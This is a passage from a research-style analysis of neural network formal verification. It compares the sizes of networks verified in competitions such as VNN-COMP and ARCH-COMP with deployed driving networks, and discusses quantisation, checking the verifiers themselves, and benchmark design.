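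Quantisation produces a different network, so a proof about the original doesn't apply to it. One can try to prove that the two networks' outputs always stay close, but according to Murray, existing methods for this assume that both networks use real arithmetic.

Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, verify the quantised network directly by translating its exact integer arithmetic into a mixed-integer problem for an optimisation solver. This approach solved more instances than earlier methods that reasoned about individual bits. The rounding steps still make the problem difficult, because an 8-bit output can have up to 256 separate levels, compared with the two straight pieces of an ordinary ReLU.

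The traffic sign networks in VNN-COMP are an extreme case of quantisation, and no tool produced a proof for them in 2025. The largest has 1,775,264 parameters. Another has 1,005,584 parameters, all of which are either +1 or −1.

### Checking the verifier

The verifier may itself have bugs. Counterexamples are easy to check, but a VNN-COMP tool that reports a proof only has to answer "unsat". Kaulen and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require a proof that another program can check.

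For a verifier that uses branch and bound, such a proof could list every finished subproblem with the inequalities that rule out a counterexample in it. The checker would only have to confirm that the arithmetic is right and no case is missing. The two-neuron example would need three entries. The quadrotor stability proof took 1.1 billion subproblems, so at 100 bytes each its list would fill 110 gigabytes.

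The alternative is to verify the verifier once, as Tobler and colleagues did. Their certifier handles networks with 8 to 12 hidden layers of 128 to 512 neurons, the smallest of which has about 216,000 parameters. It computes with exact fractions, which is so slow that preparing the first layer of the photograph network took tens of hours. Murray's version prepares the whole network in under 20 seconds by using 64-bit arithmetic with a proven limit on the error. A theorem prover has checked Murray's mathematics, but not the 2,000 lines of Python that issue the certificates.

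A checked proof can also fail to hold for the running network if it describes that network inaccurately. The certifier that Murray fooled with large biases was formally verified. Checking eliminates mistakes in the verifier's logic, but it doesn't show whether the device rounds numbers the way the proof assumes.

### The loss of size

The physics network, whose proof includes a margin for 32-bit rounding, has 4.2 million weights, about a thirtieth of VGG-16's 138 million parameters. Proofs about C code are limited to roughly 512 neurons, and VGG-16 has 13.6 million, about 26,000 times as many. Both ratios compare different kinds of problem, because most of the VGG-16 proofs probably let only a few pixels vary and the physics network has only 28 inputs.

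The logic problems allow a fairer comparison because Manino also built that benchmark for VNN-COMP. In 2025, three neural network verifiers solved every instance, on networks of up to 35,000 parameters. ESBMC solved networks of only up to about 700 parameters, so covering the code made the largest solvable network about 50 times smaller. There was also a gap on the control networks, where verifiers that assume real arithmetic had already decided all 296 properties, while CBMC decided 80.

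Using Murray's margins takes far less work than verifying the code, but so far his certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks. The driving networks in openpilot use convolution and attention, and they have about eight times as many parameters as the physics network.

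## Whether the gap is closing or widening

Since 2022, deployed driving networks have probably grown faster than the networks that verifiers can handle, but the evidence is limited. The largest network in VNN-COMP stayed the same size from 2022 to 2025, and the controllers in ARCH-COMP stayed the same size from 2025 to 2026, while one carmaker's network grew tenfold from one generation to the next. Over the same years, verifiers also decided many more questions about networks of a given size, so network size alone understates the field's progress.

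### The gap as a ratio

Let D be the size of a deployed network and V the size of a verified one, so that the gap is G = D/V. If D doubles every T_D years and V doubles every T_V years, then after t years

G(t) = G(0) × 2^(t/T_D − t/T_V).

The gap widens whenever T_D is shorter than T_V, even if verified networks are growing fast. If deployed networks double in size every year and verified ones every two years, then after four years deployed networks are 16 times as large and verified ones are 4 times as large, so the ratio between them has quadrupled. If V doesn't grow at all, the gap doubles as often as D does.

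The ratio today depends on which networks one compares. The table uses openpilot's ordinary driving networks, which have about 33 million parameters, and Li Auto's on-vehicle model, which has more than 4 billion, so the last column gives minimum values.

| Verified side | Parameters | Gap to openpilot | Gap to Li Auto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest network entered in VNN-COMP 2025 (VGG-16) | 138 million | 0.24 | 29 |
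| Largest network with a probabilistic guarantee (HRNetV2) | 65.9 million | 0.5 | 61 |
| Largest image network proved with every pixel varying (CNN-7) | about 17 million | 1.9 | 240 |
| Camera-based braking controller, proved for part of its starting states | 220,000 | 150 | 18,000 |
| Largest ARCH-COMP controller proved for its full initial set (quadrotor) | 9,347 | 3,500 | 430,000 |

A ratio below 1 means the deployed network is smaller. The ratio changes by a factor of almost 15,000 depending on which verified network is used, but by a factor of only about 120 depending on which deployed network is used. Anyone who quotes a single figure for the gap therefore has to name the kind of proof.

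### The largest network entered

The 2020 edition of VNN-COMP was a friendly comparison in which participants ran their own tools on their own machines, so a common series begins with *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021). Its size column appears to give file sizes, which need converting to parameter counts. The column lists 54.6k for ACAS Xu, whose networks have 13,305 parameters each, or 53,220 bytes at four bytes per parameter. The largest digit classifier confirms this. Its six layers of 256 neurons have 532,490 parameters, which take up 2.03 megabytes (of 1,048,576 bytes each), the same figure as in the column.

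The largest entry in 2021 was a network for looking up records in a database. Its 336.5-megabyte file has room for about 88 million parameters, but nearly all of them are zero, so the file compresses to 790 kilobytes. The next largest entry was an image classifier with about 2.5 million parameters.

Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022) report in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* that VGG-16 was entered a year later. Nobody had entered a larger network by 2025. The largest entry therefore grew either 1.6-fold or 56-fold from 2021 to 2022, depending on whether one counts the zeros, and then stayed the same size for three years, so a doubling time can't describe its growth.

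The line stayed flat even though the best tool, at least, could have handled something larger. α,β-CROWN decided 15 VGG-16 instances in 2022, 15 in 2023 and all 18 in 2025, although the instances got harder after 2022. That year they let at most about 95,000 input values vary, because properties covering the full image caused trouble for the program that reads the specification files. By 2023 some of them covered all 150,528 values, according to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*.

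Most of the other teams showed less interest. In 2024, when teams first voted on which benchmarks should count towards the main ranking, at most three of the eight chose VGG-16, fewer than the required half. A designer who entered a network twice as large could expect few teams to try to verify it.

### Proofs with every pixel varying

Proofs that allow every pixel of an image to vary are a better basis for tracking the trend, because VGG-16's proofs may mostly concern a few pixels. The table lists the largest image networks with such proofs. The last row comes from tests on networks with certified training, run outside the competition's time limits.

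| Year | Network | Parameters | ReLU neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Convolutional classifier for CIFAR-10 | 2.5 million | about 62,000 |
| 2022 | Residual networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet | 3.6–7.9 million | 172,000–287,000 |
| 2022 | Simplified U-Net, which labels each pixel | not given | at least 275,000 |
| 2023 | Vision transformers | up to 76,000 | not given |
| 2025 | TinyImageNet and Metaroom networks | 3.6–7.4 million | 172,000 for TinyImageNet |
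| 2026 | CNN-7 | about 17 million | about 230,000 |

The first row assumes that at least one of α,β-CROWN's 148 proofs on a set of three networks was for the largest of them. The second row gives a range because some published parameter counts are probably byte counts. Müller and colleagues list 10.1, 15.2 and 14.4 million parameters for three residual networks that later reports put at 2.5, 3.8 and 3.6 million, a ratio of about four each time. The same error would explain the 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters that Zhou, Brix and colleagues gave for such networks, the largest of which would then have 7.9 million.

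The second reason is that the results are not broken down by network. α,β-CROWN proved 69 of 98 properties across the five networks. At most 10 of those proofs can belong to the smallest network, 24 to the next smallest and 16 to the largest, so at least 19 must belong to the other two, which have 3.6 and 3.8 million parameters.

The largest formally verified network grew from 2.5 million parameters in 2021 to 17 million in 2026, doubling about every 1.8 years. The doubling time is 3.6 years if the starting point is the 7.9 million reached in 2022. Both estimates may be too optimistic, because CNN-7 was already a standard network before 2026 and somebody may have published a similar proof earlier.

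The growth since 2022 disappears when size is measured in neurons. CNN-7 has more parameters than the residual networks mainly because of one fully connected layer, and it has fewer ReLU neurons than the 2022 U-Net. Neuron count is a better guide than parameter count to how hard a network is to verify, so the doubling times above should be read as optimistic.

The 2023 row shows a drop in the largest network with a definite whole-image proof, from at least 3.6 million parameters to 76,000, a factor of at least 47. This drop reflects the choice of benchmarks and isn't evidence that the tools got worse. That year's scored benchmarks included no large residual networks, and the results for VGG-16 don't show whether any proof covered a whole image.

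### The smaller CIFAR-100 benchmark

The CIFAR-100 benchmark went from four networks to two, which may be a second sign of a plateau. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) quotes the benchmark's designers as saying they reused it "with a reduced complexity".

However, the designers removed the smallest network as well as the one with the most parameters, which has 7.9 million parameters but only 68,836 ReLU neurons. They kept the network with the most neurons of the four, which has 286,820 neurons and 3.8 million parameters.

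The time limit probably influenced the choice. In 2022 all five residual networks, including the one for TinyImageNet, shared a single benchmark, whose limits added up to

10 × 240 + 16 × 300 + 72 × 200 = 21,600 seconds,

or exactly the six hours allowed. In 2024 the designers wanted 100 pictures for each CIFAR-100 network at 100 seconds apiece. Two networks take 20,000 seconds, and four would have taken 40,000, or about 11 hours. They could have entered the other two networks as a separate benchmark, as they did with TinyImageNet, so the limit isn't a complete explanation.

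The results on these networks give little sign of change in either direction. α,β-CROWN proved 69 of 95 properties (73%) in 2022 and 237 of 333 (71%) in 2025, excluding those with a known counterexample. Its time limit for each picture fell from 200 to 300 seconds in 2022 to 100 in 2025, which suggests that it became faster. But the 2022 figure includes the two networks that the designers later removed, and the two years used different pictures.

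### Closed loops and probabilistic guarantees

ARCH-COMP has had a category for neural network controllers since 2019, but the controllers did not get larger between its two latest editions. The 2026 edition kept the 12 benchmarks of 2025, and the tools proved, refuted and left open nearly the same ones. The tools were faster on some benchmarks. JuliaReach, for example, needed 40 minutes for the double pendulum in 2025 and 14 minutes in 2026. One year with unchanged benchmarks is not enough to estimate a doubling time for controller size.

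Camera-based control loops show a similar pattern. Cai and colleagues gave a partial proof for the greyscale braking system, and Akinwande and colleagues later gave a complete one, but the controller was no larger.

The pictures in these loops grew from 128 values in 2021 to 3,072 in 2024, but this is very weak evidence that the gap is closing. There are only two data points, and in both cases a generator produced the picture from at most five numbers, so the part that makes pictures hard to verify barely grew. If picture size kept doubling about every eight months, as it did between those two points, it would take six more doublings, or about four years, to reach openpilot's smaller input estimate of 196,608 values.

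No useful time series exists for probabilistic guarantees, since the tests of ResNet-50 and HRNetV2 both date from 2025. Network size matters less here, because these methods only need to run the network. The HRNetV2 test used 921 samples, and a car that processes 20 pictures a second runs its network that many times in 46 seconds. Li Auto could probably obtain a guarantee of this kind for its 4-billion-parameter model if it could state a suitable property. That would bring this ratio down to 1, although the guarantee would still not cover rare changes or deliberate ones.

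### How fast deployed networks grow

openpilot ought to provide the best series, because comma publishes its driving networks and each release has a date. At present there is one usable size for the ordinary device, the figure of about 33 million derived from comma's 2026 announcement. The 1-billion-parameter model came out in the same year and runs on different hardware, so the two sizes don't give a growth rate.

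Li Xiang compared two generations of Li Auto's models, one with about 400 million parameters and the other with 4 billion, but didn't give the time between them. That tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, which would take verifiers between 6 and 12 years at one doubling every 1.8 to 3.6 years. Successive models from one carmaker are unlikely to be that far apart, so on this comparison the gap for whole-image proofs has widened.

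The tenfold figure may overstate the growth, because it seems to leave out a vision-language model that the older cars also ran. If that model had 2 billion parameters, the total grew from 2.4 to 4 billion. Verifiers could have matched that growth in 1.3 to 2.7 years, which is a plausible interval between two models. Unless the size of the vision-language model is known, it is uncertain whether the gap closed or widened.

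Even a firm figure for Li Auto would describe only one company, and comma has its own reasons to keep its driving policy small. Showing an industry trend would require dated sizes from several makers, preferably listed separately for each network in the car. Projecting either company's figures to 2030 would be a mistake.

### Progress that size hides

Several sets of networks stayed the same while α,β-CROWN improved. The next table counts proofs and counterexamples together.

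| Networks | Instances | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three CIFAR-10 classifiers (oval21) | 30 | 14 decided (2021) | 26 decided (2022) |
| Three digit classifiers | 90 | 70 decided (2021) | 84 decided (2022) |
| Two vision transformers | 200 | 79 decided (2023) | 125 decided (2025) |

The time limits for the first two sets didn't change from 2021 to 2022, but the organisers offered a wider choice of machines that year, so some of the improvement could come from hardware. The comparison for vision transformers is more reliable because α,β-CROWN used the same type of machine in both years. However, the designers may have sampled different images, which can change the count somewhat.

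Verification times fell most clearly on ACAS Xu. In 2017, Reluplex took 50 hours on one property of one network. By 2021, nnenum decided 185 of the 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds each, and in 2022 it decided all of them.

Tools also began to support more kinds of layers. In 2021 the α,β-CROWN team entered two residual networks because many tools could process only plain feedforward ones, and only four tools proved any of the networks' properties. At the time, the team called a network with 14,436 ReLU neurons relatively large. In 2022 two engineers from Changan Automobile, a Chinese carmaker, proposed the U-Net benchmark, arguing that driving depends on more than classifying pictures. The network labels the pixels of a small picture of a car, and each property requires it to label more than about 90% of them correctly under any permitted change to the picture. α,β-CROWN proved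 39 of these properties, MN-BaB 19 and VeriNet 3. Transformers and trigonometric functions followed in 2023.

Support for new kinds of layer matters for deployed systems, since openpilot's networks use attention. Adding that support also brings errors. Marabou reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer properties in 2023, but the α,β-CROWN team then found that Marabou's method could report a proof where a counterexample should exist. Brix and colleagues attribute the problem to Gurobi, the solver Marabou used for this benchmark. Counts from 2021 are even less dependable, because tools didn't yet have to supply their counterexamples. When tools disagreed, the organisers considered a majority vote and a rule that marked a result as wrong only if one tool disagreed with all the others.

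### Two readings of the flat series

The flat series may mean that verifiers are near their limit while deployed networks keep growing. The design of the CIFAR-100 benchmark supports this. Its designers first tried adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures altered to fool it, and found that it "leads to unverifiable models". Certified training, which trains for tight bounds, made the networks too easy to verify and less accurate when used alone. The designers settled on a mixture in which certified training had a weight of 95 or 99%. In 2022, therefore, verifiers could handle networks of a few million parameters only if those networks had been trained to be verifiable.

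When a verifier splits unstable neurons into cases, a large speed-up lets it handle only a few more of them in the worst case. Software can therefore improve steadily while the size of the networks it can verify grows slowly. The vision transformers had at most 76,000 parameters in both 2023 and 2025, although tools solved more of their instances in 2025.

The other reading is that competitions hold sizes steady, so the series show the limits of the benchmarks rather than the tools. The rules have capped each benchmark at six hours since 2021. From 2023 to 2025 teams chose from the same three types of machine, whose larger GPU was already available in 2022. Designers fill the time allowed. The U-Net benchmark had 72 instances of 300 seconds each and oval21 had 30 of 720 seconds, both exactly six hours in total. If a network twice as large takes twice as long per picture, its designer has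 to halve the number of pictures to stay under the cap.

The scoring doesn't reward size either. A proof about VGG-16 earns ten points, the same as a proof about an ACAS Xu network with a ten-thousandth as many parameters. Benchmark designers also have good reasons to keep the same networks, because reusing a benchmark saves them work and makes results easier to compare.

Researchers outside the competition use more computing time. The complete braking proof took 1,043 GPU-hours, about 174 times the six hours that a whole VNN-COMP benchmark gets. The CNN-7 tests allowed 1,000 seconds per picture, ten times the competition's limit for CIFAR-100.

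The second reading explains the flat line for VGG-16 well, and it explains the one for ARCH-COMP almost by definition. It is less convincing for whole-image proofs, where the largest network has no more neurons than one from 2022, despite ten times as long per picture and training designed to make verification easier. Unless somebody has published a larger proof, that looks like a limit of the tools. It could also reflect habit, because researchers who study certified training test CNN-7 to compare their results with earlier work.

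### Data that could settle it

Müller and colleagues proposed scored benchmarks specifically for tracking progress from year to year, and Brix and colleagues repeated the proposal in 2023. An earlier attempt shows that such a benchmark needs a fixed list of instances as well as fixed networks. In 2021 the organisers combined two CIFAR-10 networks from 2020 with a larger one to measure the field's progress. α,β-CROWN decided 190 instances that year and only 129 in 2022, although the description of the benchmark hadn't changed, while nnenum's count rose from 75 to 85. The most likely explanation is that the organisers ran fewer instances the second time.

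A better test would use a set of networks with the same design and training, doubling in size from 1 million to 128 million parameters, with every pixel free to vary. Each year's result would be the largest network on which a tool decides at least half the instances. That size will hardly change if the tools are near their limit, but if the benchmarks are keeping the series flat, it will rise even in years when VNN-COMP's own networks stay the same. Testing some of the networks with longer time limits would show how much the six-hour cap matters.

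Much of this is possible with existing material. The competition reports list the version of most tools that took part, so somebody could run the versions from 2021 to 2025 on one machine and one list of instances. That would separate the effect of better software from that of better hardware. A smaller experiment would be to run the 2025 version of α,β-CROWN on the 16 pictures used in 2022 for the discarded CIFAR-100 network, which has 7.9 million parameters. If it solved about the same share of these as of the pictures for the networks the designers kept, the cut from four networks to two would no longer look like a way to avoid harder networks.

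Measuring deployed networks would take less computation. Counting the parameters, neurons and input values in the network files of successive openpilot releases would give a dated series for one system on one type of device. All three counts are needed because a release can leave the parameter count unchanged and still process larger images. Li Auto could settle the question of its own networks' growth by publishing the size of the second model in its older cars.
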